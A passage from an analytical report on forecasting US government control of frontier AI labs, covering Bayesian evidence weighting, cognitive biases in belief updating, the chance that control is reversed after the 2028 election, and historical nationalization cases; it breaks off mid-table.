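Several judges are better than one if the forecaster combines their answers sensibly. If the judges gave a likelihood for each end state, the forecaster should average those before calculating a ratio. If they gave only ratios, the forecaster should convert them to decibans and average those, because a plain average depends on which way round the ratios are stated. For example, if three judges put a ratio at 1, 2 and 16, the plain average is 6.3, but the same opinions stated the other way round, as 1, 1/2 and 1/16, have an average that implies a ratio of only 1.9. In decibans, the judges' ratios are 0, 3 and 12, which average 5. That is a ratio of 3.2, and the result is the same whichever way round the ratios are stated.

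Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, warns that nobody can combine jurors' weights with confidence, because each juror may exaggerate or play down the same item by a different amount. Averaging is still worth doing, since it helped the intelligence analysts in the 2018 experiment by Mandel and colleagues. Adding the judges' weights together is a serious mistake. If three people each give the stake 3 decibans, it is still worth 3, because they all judged the same piece of evidence.

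A judge who can't settle on one number can give a range instead. Good suggests treating an uncertain weight as a bell curve and asking for its quartiles, the two values that leave an even chance of the true weight lying between them. Suppose these are 1.5 and 4.5 decibans for the stake and −6 and −2 for the accord. The midpoints, 3 and −4, add up to −1. The half-widths, 1.5 and 2, combine as squares:

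√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5

So if the errors in the two judgments are independent, there is an even chance that the combined weight lies between −3.5 and 1.5 decibans. Because that range includes zero, the forecaster doesn't know whether the two signs together favor nationalization or arm's length.

Varying the two least certain likelihoods in the example leads to a similar conclusion. These are the chance of a stake under arm's length and the chance of an accord under nationalization. The table shows the results of raising and lowering each by 0.1.

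| Stake under arm's length | Accord under nationalization | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 9% | 31% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% | 49% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 13% | 45% | 43% |

(The last two rows each add up to 101% because of rounding.) The probability of partnership rises above 23% in every row, so that result is fairly robust. The probability of nationalization starts at 11% and ends anywhere from 3% to 13%, so a forecaster shouldn't put much weight on its fall to 7%.

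With the weaker figures used earlier for a stake (50%, 50% and 40%), the forecast after both signs is about 5%, 29% and 66%. Changing the starting probabilities also changes the result. With the original likelihoods, starting from 6%, 10% and 84% gives about 4%, 18% and 77%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the government buys shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the same month. If one White House decision led to all three purchases, the second and third add almost no evidence, because once the policy exists, further purchases are nearly certain under every end state. Treating the purchases as three independent signs would mean multiplying by the stake's likelihoods three times, which would cut the probability of arm's length from 66% to 20%.

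The exact rule, in Good, is:

weight of A and B together = weight of A + weight of B, given A

A forecaster can add the weights of two signposts only if the signposts are independent within each end state. To test this, the forecaster can assume that one end state, such as partnership, is definitely coming and ask whether seeing the first signpost would make the second more likely. If it would, the second needs a smaller weight. If the second merely repeats the first, its likelihood given the first is 100% under every hypothesis, so its weight is zero.

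Forecasters can correct for this in two ways. They can group signs by their common cause and count the cause once, as "the government adopts a policy of buying shares in frontier labs". Or they can discount repeats, for instance by giving the second purchase half the weight of the first and the third a quarter. If the first purchase is worth 3 decibans, the three together are then worth 1.75 × 3 ≈ 5.3 decibans. The table shows the forecast after the three purchases and the accord.

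| Treatment of the three stakes | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| Grouped as one policy | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| Repeats discounted | 9% | 49% | 42% |

Double counting makes partnership look like the clear favorite, when it should still be behind arm's length or only a little ahead of it. Grouping is better when a single decision explains all the purchases. Discounting suits cases where each purchase could easily have failed, because the labs negotiated separately or Congress had to approve each one. The half and the quarter are only a convention, and a forecaster who can estimate the conditional likelihoods should use those instead.

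Even the stake and the accord may share a cause. If the labs offered shares in return for being spared a statute, both came from one bargain, and the forecaster should count them as one piece of evidence. The same applies when five news outlets repeat a claim by one unnamed official.

Forecasters can also double count evidence that their starting probability already reflects. Good argues that jurors shouldn't treat the fact that someone is on trial as evidence of guilt, because the reasons for the trial will come up again as evidence during it. Similarly, a prediction market's price already reflects last month's news, so a forecaster who starts from that price should update only on later events.

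Dependence can also make two signs stronger evidence together than they would be if counted separately. A lab might move its model weights to a government facility for security, and a federal agency might hire people who have managed large training runs so that it can test models better. Either could happen while the lab and the government stay at arm's length. But if the agency hires those people to work at that facility, the security and testing explanations both become much less convincing.

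### What a conflict between signs can mean

Signs can conflict because of noise alone. When many small independent weights add up, their total roughly follows a bell curve, and Turing showed that its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its expected value. If a list of signs should, on average, yield 9 decibans in favor of the truth, a likelihood ratio of about 8, the standard deviation is also about 9, so the total will favor the wrong end state roughly one time in six. When noise is the likeliest explanation, the forecaster can add up the weights without resolving the conflict.

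Different parts of the government may also want different things. Anthropic joined the White House accord four days after the Pentagon's appeals court victory over the company. It would be a mistake to add these events up as evidence about a single actor, or to dismiss either of them. The IAPS participants estimated that a government-led project would have a 46% chance of being controlled by the military or intelligence agencies and a 54% chance of being controlled by a civilian department.

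A forecaster can build that split into the likelihoods. Suppose a Pentagon plan for a training center has a 50% chance of appearing if the military is going to nationalize a lab, and a 10% chance if the Energy Department is. With the same 46/54 split, the plan's likelihood given nationalization is 0.46 × 50% + 0.54 × 10%, or about 28%. If the plan appears, it also changes the split, making military control more likely than civilian control. Later signs from the Pentagon then deserve more attention.

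Conflicting signs may be about different labs. Suppose officials buy shares in one lab and decide against buying shares in another. Starting from the same 11%, 23% and 66%, the forecast for the first lab moves to 16%, 34% and 49%. For the second lab, the likelihoods are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, and the forecast moves to 7%, 15% and 77%. Averaging the two gives about 12%, 25% and 63%, close to the starting point, even though partnership is now more than twice as likely at the first lab as at the second. This is another reason to keep a separate forecast for each lab and calculate the headline figure from those.

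The most troublesome possibility is that the list of end states lacks the right one. The definitions used here assign every arrangement to one of the three, but arm's length is a catch-all, so it can include a future that nobody considered when setting the likelihoods. Suppose the United States and China agree to let an international agency inspect the labs and halt their training runs. The forecaster had put the chance of such an agreement at 2% under nationalization, 3% under partnership and 2% under arm's length. Bayes' rule gives 10%, 31% and 59%, which looks like an ordinary update.

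The warning is in the total that Bayes' rule divides by, which is the overall chance the forecaster gave to seeing the sign:

(11% × 2%) + (23% × 3%) + (66% × 2%) = 2.2%

The corresponding total for the stake was 40%. Dividing by the total always makes the results add up to 100%, which hides the problem when evidence is improbable under every end state on the list.

Adding an end state can then change the forecast substantially. Suppose that the forecaster would have given international control a 3% chance at the outset, reducing the other end states' chances in proportion, and that the agreement has a 50% chance of appearing if international control is coming. The forecast becomes 6% nationalization, 18% partnership, 35% arm's length and 41% international control.

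This test is easy to misuse because any detailed sequence of events is improbable. Ten independent signs, each with an even chance of appearing, will produce any particular pattern less than once in a thousand times, whatever the end state. So the forecaster should apply the test to single signs and count the surprises. A 2% event will happen occasionally, but if a list has twenty independent signs at 2% each, three or more will appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

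Forecasters may also invent an end state to fit the news. Good gives the example of a trial in which the evidence strongly favors guilt over innocence, and someone then suggests that the accused was framed. A frame-up would explain all the evidence, because it is designed to produce it, but few defendants are framed. An end state added late therefore needs a starting probability that would have seemed fair before the surprise, and fresh evidence afterward. Setting aside a few percent for "something else" from the beginning makes this easier.

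### How people misjudge evidence

The arithmetic is useful only if it beats intuition, and experiments suggest that intuition goes wrong in fairly regular ways. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky 1990) includes an early version of studies that Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin published in 1992. They asked 16 Stanford students to imagine spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. The students saw twelve samples, all with more heads than tails, and estimated the chance that the coin favored heads. The most accurate student would win $20.

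| Sample | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, so three heads out of three is exactly as informative as ten out of seventeen. The students' answers implied that they gave the lopsidedness of the sample nearly six times as much weight as its size, when the two should have counted equally. For nationalization forecasts, one dramatic speech is like three heads in a row, and a long, dull record of contracts and hiring that leans slightly one way is like 19 heads out of 33.

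In another of these studies, 40 students also received a starting probability for each coin. When that probability was 10%, seven heads in ten spins should have raised it to 36%, but the median answer was 60%. Starting probabilities for nationalization are about that low, so the same error would cause many false alarms.

In the other, 50 students estimated the probability that a coin was the type that came up heads 60% of the time, rather than a second type. For seven heads in twelve spins, the correct answer was 54% if the second type was a fair coin and 95% if it came up heads only 25% of the time. The students' median answers were 55% and 65%. They judged how well the spins fitted the type they had in mind and largely ignored how badly they fitted the other one. A person who asks only whether a federal stake "looks like nationalization" likewise ignores how well the stake fits other outcomes.

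Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a task closer to watching for signposts, because the situation could change partway through. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from a mostly red urn. The computer could switch permanently to a mostly blue urn before any draw, and after each draw participants estimated the chance that it had switched. Each person did 18 rounds of ten draws. Across conditions, the urns' color mix ranged from 60–40 to 90–10, and the chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%. The screen showed the mix and the chance of a switch throughout.

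When switches were common and the urns very different, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 points, but people raised it by only 12. When switches were rare and the urns similar, it should have raised the estimate by about 6 points, but people raised it by 2. People reacted too little in both conditions, but the shortfall was much larger where the evidence was strongest. Massey and Wu also fitted a model to the complete sets of answers. It implied that people gave the least informative balls about 1.8 times their proper weight and the most informative ones about 0.8 times. They call this pattern system neglect, because people respond to the signal and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. The pattern persisted throughout the session, despite feedback after every round.

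If this carries over to AI policy, forecasters would overreact to ambiguous news in ordinary years, when takeovers are rare. After a shock, such as a model causing deaths, they would react too slowly to clear signs that the rules have changed.

The largest of these projects is *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024). In its first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. The decks' composition set the strength of the evidence. People gave too much weight to a card when its suit made up less than 60% of the likelier deck (in this design, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, or about 1.8 decibans), and too little when it made up more. They treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were.

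Most political news about AI labs probably falls below that level, and the errors can accumulate. Twenty independent items worth half a deciban each, all pointing the same way, should multiply the odds by ten. Someone who doubled every weight would multiply them by a hundred. People do much better with evidence that is plainly worthless. When the two decks were identical, 96% of answers stayed at exactly 50%. That is a reason to mark such signs "no diagnostic value" in advance, so that nobody has to judge them as events unfold.

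Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in settings less artificial than card decks, where, as with a federal stake, nobody can look up the true likelihood. In their study, 500 basketball fans overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted to late ones. The pattern also appeared in more than 5 million sports bets and about 20 years of stock option prices. Option prices moved too much when expiry was months away, but that excess disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. Prices in a market on whether the US will nationalize a lab by 2030 are likely to move too far on today's news as well.

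The wording of the question can matter too. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people underreact when they infer the underlying state and overreact when they revise a forecast, even with the same information. Forecasters may therefore underreact when asked "which end state is coming?" and overreact when asked "will there be another stake next year?" *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which limited attention leads people to overreact when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. Those conditions describe AI policy well, but the prediction comes from a theory of attention, not from forecasts about governments.

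Experienced forecasters may have the opposite problem and hardly change their estimates. In the IAPS workshop, participants' first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones, despite the historical data and the discussion. The figures can't show whether participants already knew most of the arguments or were stubborn.

Writing down a likelihood ratio before the event guards against both errors, as long as the forecaster then applies it. If the result feels wrong, the forecaster should change a particular likelihood and record the reason, because adjusting the final probability until it feels right reintroduces the same biases.

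### When a simple scorecard is enough

Many organizations prefer counting signs to calculating with them. On an equal-weight scorecard, each sign adds a point to the end states it favors and subtracts one from those it counts against. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones, and better than experts' intuition, provided someone has chosen sensible predictors and knows whether each one counts for or against an outcome. Weights fitted to little data mostly reflect chance patterns in that data.

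A scorecard is a Bayesian calculation that gives every sign the same weight. In the running example, measured against arm's length, the stake adds a point to both nationalization and partnership, and the accord subtracts one from nationalization. The totals are 0 for nationalization, 1 for partnership and 0 for arm's length. If each point doubles the odds, the forecast becomes 9%, 37% and 54%. The full calculation gave 7%, 38% and 55%, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the likelihoods.

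The shortcut works here because the weights are similar (3 and 4 decibans), the signposts are treated as independent, and the scorecard has a column for each end state. With a single column for "more government control", the stake would score plus one and the accord minus one, so the scores would cancel and the total would not show the rise in partnership.

A scorecard fails badly when one sign is much stronger than the rest. In the earlier example, a stake with board seats or a release veto had a likelihood ratio of 15 favoring nationalization over arm's length, or nearly 12 decibans. A scorecard gives it one point, so two minor signs in the other direction would outweigh it. Splitting one sign into several entries also inflates its influence, so listing the September accord separately under auditors, internal controls and board oversight would triple its effect on the score.

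A scorecard is enough for a monthly review of about ten independent signs of roughly equal strength, and people are more likely to keep it up to date because it is simple. It should start from the base rate instead of zero and have a separate short list of signs worth 10 decibans or more. When one of those appears, the forecaster should set the scorecard aside and do the full calculation.

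## Allowing for reversal after an election

Governments sometimes give back businesses they have taken over, and the calculations so far don't allow for this. The next presidential election, in November 2028, falls inside the question period, so it is important to distinguish whether officials take control at any time before a date from whether they still have it on that date. People often confuse the two. The question drafted earlier is about whether officials take control at any time.

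### Imposed by a date, or in force on it

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government imposes control on a lab before January 2029, and a 50% chance that this control survives the change of president on January 20. The chance that the government imposes control before January 2029 and keeps it under the new president is then 20% × 50% = 10%.

Later impositions add to that. In the other 90% of futures, no control is in force after the transition, either because nobody imposed it or because it ended. Suppose the new administration has a 5% chance of imposing control during the rest of 2029 in each of those futures. If control that exists after the transition lasts to the end of the year, the two questions have these answers:

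| Question | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government impose control at any time before the end of 2029? | 20% + (80% × 5%) | 24% |
| Is control in force at the end of 2029? | (20% × 50%) + (90% × 5%) | 14.5% |

Two forecasters with the same beliefs could publish 24% and 14.5% if the first gives the chance that a takeover happens and the second gives the chance that it happens and is not reversed after an election. A researcher who would resign on the day of a takeover needs the first figure, while a charity deciding where to fund work in 2030 needs the second.

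The 50% depends on who wins. If each party has an even chance of winning the presidency, and a Republican successor would keep the control 80% of the time but a Democrat only 20%, the average is 50%. If both would keep it 80% of the time, the chance that the control is in force at the end of 2029 rises from 14.5% to about 20%. Support for a measure in the other party can therefore matter as much as how likely the current president is to adopt it.

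The starting estimate is 4.5% over 2027 to 2029. If the risk is the same each year, about 3 points fall before the inauguration and 1.5 after it. Halving the risk before the inauguration lowers the total to about 3%.

### Who can undo what

The survival rate also depends on the form that control takes. This table runs roughly from the easiest measures to undo to the hardest.

| Measure | Who can undo it | How fast |
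|---|---|---|
| Statement | The speaker, or whoever next holds the office | The same day |
| Executive order | The president or a successor, by signing another order; a court | The same day for a president, often weeks or months for a court |
| Contract | The agency, which can usually cancel and pay the costs; the company, when the term ends | Weeks or months |
| Equity stake | The department that holds the shares, by selling them; a court | Months or years |
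| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto; a court | Usually years |
| Merged staff and facilities | Nobody completely, because someone would have to rebuild the companies | Years, if ever |

A government equity stake is hard to unwind. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, which were worth nearly $44 billion a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration's investments in corporate stocks raise fears of 'crony capitalism'* (2026). Selling that many shares quickly would push down the price. Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman who opposes such stakes, said he had "no idea" how a future president could sell this one without sinking the stock (Harder, 2026, *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*). A court might reverse the purchase instead. Fortune (2026) reported in August on a shareholder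 lawsuit that seeks this, and a ruling against the government would cast doubt on its other holdings.

The order in the table isn't strict. A contract can bind several future presidents if it lasts long enough. Under the U.S. Steel deal, the company needs federal permission to close most of its plants before mid-2035, and there will be two more presidential elections before then. A statute can have an expiry date, as the compulsory powers in the DPA do, and then opponents only have to block its renewal.

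The government can also keep control of a company while the person exercising that control changes. Trump has described the golden share in U.S. Steel as one "which I control". His successor will presumably inherit that control, and may want quite different things from the company.

### How long executive orders last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, is the standard study of how long executive orders survive. She used survival analysis, the statistics medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to examine orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She explains an order's lifespan by its own features and by changes in the political climate after it is signed. Orders are more likely to be revoked when a president with different views takes office, and when the party of the president who signed them also controlled Congress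 at the time, since he then had less need to compromise.

*Executive action that lasts* repeated and extended her analysis using nearly 6,500 orders through January 2021. Presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. For non-ceremonial orders, the chance of revocation during the next full presidential term was about 11%, and a successor from the other party raised it by only about 4.5 percentage points.

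Another count found an even smaller effect. James Pfiffner and Josh Lee looked at reversals in new presidents' first 30 days (described in the Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power*, 2017). In their results on Good Authority, a political science site, reversals averaged 7.8% after the White House changed parties and 7.1% after it didn't.

For an order putting officials in charge of a lab, a 50% chance of surviving seems a more sensible starting point than 85% or 90%, though no study has estimated it. As Pfiffner and Lee point out, most orders are routine and administrative, and a new president has little reason to revoke a rule about, say, federal holidays. An order about frontier AI would be one of the few that a new president's staff had read before the inauguration. Some revocations in the data are also routine. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders at once, and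 these make up about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data.

*Executive action that lasts* reports that presidents revoked 21% of orders that do something physical, such as selling land, moving equipment or assigning staff, compared with 30% of other orders. Revoking the physical orders also changed less. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, and the Pentagon scrapped much of what came back. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the scrapped equipment was gone and the police didn't get more of it. By contrast, on his second full day in office Obama ordered the prison at Guantanamo Bay closed within a year, and it was still open when he left office.

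A forecaster should look at what officials have done under an order as well as whether it is still in force. Revoking an order that only requires a lab to obey instructions ends the government's control that day, but if the lab has handed over its model weights, the government keeps what it learned from them.

### Why ownership goes in cycles

Governments that nationalize an industry sometimes sell it and then nationalize it again. Chang, Hevia and Loayza (2010), in *Privatization and Nationalization Cycles*, explain this for countries rich in natural resources. In their model, state ownership spreads income more equally but weakens people's incentive to work hard, so the country produces less. Whether the gain in equality outweighs the lost output depends on outside conditions, such as the price of the resource, and on domestic ones, such as the tax system. When a change in these conditions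 makes the other form of ownership better, the government switches to it.

Congress has less reason to take the AI labs' shares if it can redistribute their profits through taxes. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI firms to support workers who lose their jobs. Passing it would increase regulation of AI and, if the model applies here, make public ownership slightly less likely.

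But like the oil model described earlier, this model is about money, and tax revenue wouldn't reassure an official who fears that a lab will lose its weights to China. The cycles also follow economic conditions, which may not change in time for an election. The work is stronger evidence that nationalization can be temporary than for any particular survival rate.

### Four reversals

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training runs and safety tests. Republicans promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

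The new administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By 2026 it was testing frontier models before release under Trump's own order. The staff and their working relations with the labs had lasted longer than the original order, so a forecaster who tracked only that order would have wrongly seen a complete reversal. The platform was also a useful signpost because it gave six months' warning that the order would be reversed.

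Wilson took over the railroads at the end of 1917. They went back to their owners on March 1, 1920, while he was still president but after the Republicans had won Congress in November 1918. A month after that election, William McAdoo, who was running the railroads for Wilson, asked Congress to extend federal control by five years, and Congress refused.

Returning the lines was fairly simple because the companies still existed. The government had in effect rented the lines, guaranteeing the owners an income based on their earnings before the takeover. The shareholders still held their shares, and most of the managers were still in their jobs.

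**Atomic energy.** In August 1946 Truman signed a law that gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's reactors and the material to fuel them. Republicans won Congress three months later and left the monopoly in place. Eisenhower, a Republican, became president in January 1953, but Congress did not let private companies own reactors under license until August 1954. The government owned the fuel for another ten years, and it has never given up its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

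Government control of atomic energy was the most durable of the four, partly because it rested on a statute and partly because the industry had grown up inside a government project, so there were no earlier owners demanding their property back. A national AI project that trained its own models from the beginning would resemble this case, but if officials seized OpenAI, its shareholders would immediately go to court.

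Britain's Labour government nationalized most of the steel industry in February 1951 and lost an election that October. The Conservatives passed a law in 1953 to sell the companies, then spent years finding buyers. One of the largest, Richard Thomas & Baldwins, stayed in state ownership throughout. Labour returned to power in 1964 and renationalized the industry in 1967. The Conservatives did not sell it when they governed from 1970 to 1974, but Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, sold it in 1988. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday to let ministers direct operations at British Steel's Scunthorpe works.

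In 1951 the government bought the companies but left them as separate businesses under their own names, and the next government started selling them within two years. After 1967 the government merged fourteen companies into one corporation, which stayed in public ownership for 21 years. Other things had also changed, including the industry's finances, so the merger can't fully explain the difference. But the difference is what the earlier table would predict, and it arose even though a British government with a majority can repeal a law without facing a presidential veto.

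| Case | Legal form | Time from the start to the main reversal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | 15 months | The testing institute |
| Railroads | Presidential order and temporary statute | 26 months | Stronger regulation |
| Atomic energy | Statute and government facilities | 8 years | Weapons, laboratories and licensing |
| British steel, 1951 | Statute and share ownership | About 2 years, to the law that began the sales | One large company and a supervisory board |
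| British steel, 1967 | Statute and merged companies | 21 years | No state ownership |

### Whether crises leave something behind

The last column is relevant to the economist Robert Higgs's argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government in the United States grows like a ratchet. It takes on new powers in a war or depression and gives up many of them afterward, but never returns to where it would have been without the crisis. Agencies and court precedents survive, and people who have lived with federal control come to think of it as normal. Higgs was a critic of large government, but his argument doesn't depend on sharing that view.

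The railroads fit it well, since the law that returned them to private owners left the government with more power over them than it had before the war. Officials also found it easier to take the lines again, and did so during World War II, in 1948 and in 1950. Atomic energy fits even better, since a wartime project became a permanent state role. So does the DPA, which dates from the Korean War. It soon lost its seizure powers, but Congress was still extending it in 2026.

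The other two cases provide weaker support. British steel had no comparable crisis in 1951 or 1967, and after 1988 the state owned none of it. Biden's order left behind an institute, but the order wasn't a response to a war or a disaster, and testing might have become federal policy anyway once models could hack into banks.

Some trace of any large program will survive, so a believer in Higgs's argument can nearly always find a residue that seems to support it. Federal regulation of railroads had been growing since 1887, and Congress might well have strengthened it in the 1920s without the war. To test Higgs's claim fairly, a forecaster would have to specify the expected residue in advance and compare it with what the earlier trend would have produced.

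Still, the cases justify two adjustments. When control ends, the forecaster should assign some of the probability to partnership or much stricter regulation, rather than returning all of it to the earlier arm's-length arrangement. The chance of a second takeover should also be higher than the chance of the first was, because the legal drafts and experienced officials will still be there. In the earlier example, futures in which the new president ended the control had the same 5% chance of a later imposition as all the others. Raising that to 10% for those futures adds half a percentage point to the chance that control is in force at the end of 2029.

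### The electoral calendar

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They flipped seven Senate seats, according to the Associated Press's *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). The new Congress meets in January, and Trump keeps his veto. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him promising to become "Mr. Veto" and adding that the two sides would probably make deals at some point.

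Overriding a veto takes 67 senators. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) put Democrats and allied independents at 54 seats the morning after the election, with two undecided. Even if they won both, they would need at least eleven Republicans.

| Period | Who can impose control | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 to November 7, 2028 | Trump, under existing laws; Congress and Trump together, by a new one | Trump; courts; Congress, mainly by refusing money |
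| November 8, 2028 to January 20, 2029 | The same, though a new Congress takes over on January 3 | The same, with a successor preparing to act |
| January 20 to December 31, 2029 | The new president, alone or with Congress | The new president, starting on the first day |

Divided government makes a new law less likely to pass, but more informative if it does. A statute on frontier labs in 2027 or 2028 would need a Democratic Congress and either Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes. It would therefore have support in both parties from the start, and whoever won in 2028 would have less reason to repeal it. It would most likely be part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as an annual spending bill, where a short clause about AI could attract little notice.

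Some of Trump's measures depend on his party, and others depend on him personally. He can't run again in 2028, so the second group will pass to a new president in January 2029 even if the Republicans win.

The date of a forecast question matters for the same reason. A question about control in force on January 19, 2029 would miss the transition, and one about January 21 would catch only orders revoked on the first day. The end of 2029 gives a new president eleven months, which is probably enough time to reverse orders and contracts but not statutes, judging by atomic energy and British steel, where the new law came about 19 months after the change of government.

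### Where the parties stand on public ownership

The boldest proposal is from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats. He introduced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported on its text the same day. According to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% in shares. Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and use them to "block decisions that hurt the American people".

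This plan is a borderline case under the definitions used here, because the drafted question requires majority voting control, and exactly half the votes can block a decision but not pass one alone. In practice, the other half would belong to many different investors, so the commission might usually get its way. Half the stock also might not give it half the votes if founders hold special shares. A forecaster should decide in advance how to count such a fund, for example based on whether it could appoint most of the board.

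TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing when Sanders introduced it. The midterms improved its prospects less than one might expect, because Democrats disagree about ownership. Jennifer Granholm, Biden's energy secretary, ruled out state ownership of whole enterprises but told Harder that government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice". Casten thinks buying into public companies is dangerous. Several former Biden officials want to replace Trump's improvised deals with a formal investment fund, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. Others would prefer to slow the technology down. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported. By December, Sanders himself was calling AI a national emergency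 and promoting a permanent ban on superintelligence, the Associated Press reported. Banning the most advanced models, unlike owning half of the companies that build them, is not a step toward nationalization.

Republicans are split as well. In June Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on certain economic issues, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). But Trump wants companies to give up shares voluntarily, while Sanders would compel them. Vice President JD Vance has described his party's move from Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, to Alexander Hamilton, who wanted government to build up industry. The conservative site Townhall reports this in *Sam Altman Is Looking to Hand Uncle Sam a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) and calls the overlap with Sanders disappointing. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has warned against stakes in large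 AI companies partly because of what Democrats might do with them.

Some Democrats have noticed the same opportunity. Doug Farrar, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, told Semafor that the government's stakes in AI suppliers could give leverage to a future president of either party, especially a Democrat who wanted to regulate the industry. The agreement between Sacks and Farrar on what a stake makes possible is better evidence than either man's opinion of whether it would be good.

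Congress may also give the practice a firmer legal basis. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill included an account from which the Pentagon could buy shares in private companies (Reason, *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies*, 2026). The account covers minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, and caps investments at $500 million and ownership at 50%, so it wouldn't apply to the frontier labs. But extending an existing account to AI would be much easier than creating a new one.

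Polls are a limited guide because support for public ownership varies widely with the question. In July, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier* reported that support was still 64% when the question named Sanders, so partisan feeling about him made little difference. But in a CNBC survey from the same month, only 19% of voters approved of the government owning stakes in US companies, and 49% thought it inappropriate. The first question was about a fund that would benefit the public, while the CNBC question was about government ownership in general. A campaign over a real bill would involve both descriptions, so support would probably fall between these two results.

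Agreement is broader on control of the technology itself. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, think it very important that government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That makes regulation more likely to last, but it doesn't favor nationalization in particular, because people who want AI under human control may not want politicians to control it.

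### Which signs to discount

A sign should count for less when the control it points to both depends on one president and could easily be ended by a successor. Trump's stakes are largely his own project, but they are slow to sell and some Democrats would like to keep them.

| Sign | Who supports it | Discount for control at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The president says government should run a lab | One president | Large |
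| Labs make voluntary promises to the White House | One president and the companies | Large |
| An order puts officials in charge of a lab | One president, unless leaders of the other party endorse it | Large, but smaller once staff or weights have moved |
| The government buys voting shares in a lab | Trump, with interest from some Democrats | Moderate |
| Officials test models before release | Biden's and Trump's administrations | Small |
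| A law passed in 2027 or 2028 gives officials authority over training and release | Necessarily some of both parties | Small |

A sign that needs only a small discount for possible reversal can still be uninformative. Federal testing has survived one change of party and would probably survive another, but it still doesn't help forecasters tell the end states apart.

The discount for possible reversal belongs in the survival rate rather than the likelihood ratio. Suppose the chance of nationalization before January 2029 is 6%, and the president announces that he wants to take over a lab. If that announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability rises to 16%. If such personal control has a 25% chance of surviving the transition, the chance that it is still in force afterward is 4%. If leaders of both parties instead introduce a bill to take over a lab, with a likelihood ratio of only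 2, the probability rises to 11%. But with an 80% chance of survival, 9% remains after the transition. The bill is therefore the stronger sign of a lasting takeover, even though the announcement raises the probability of a takeover before the election by more.

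## Scoring the signposts and revising them

The forecast question drafted earlier closes at the end of 2029, and disputes could delay the answer until the following March. Even then, a single answer is weak evidence of who forecast well. If the answer is No, a forecaster who said 4.5% gave that result a 95.5% chance, and the Manifold traders who said 47% gave it a 53% chance, so it favors the first forecast by a ratio of only 1.8. To learn sooner, a forecaster can turn each signpost into a short question with its own deadline, then check how much the answer would matter and how well people predict it.

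### Measuring how informative a signpost is

For each signpost, the forecaster writes down the chance that it appears by the deadline, the probability of nationalization if it does, and the probability if it doesn't. The numbers below are invented, apart from the 4.5% starting probability for 2027 to 2029. Each signpost has a deadline of June 30, 2028.

| Signpost | Chance of Yes | Forecast if Yes | Forecast if No | Average change | Share of the maximum |
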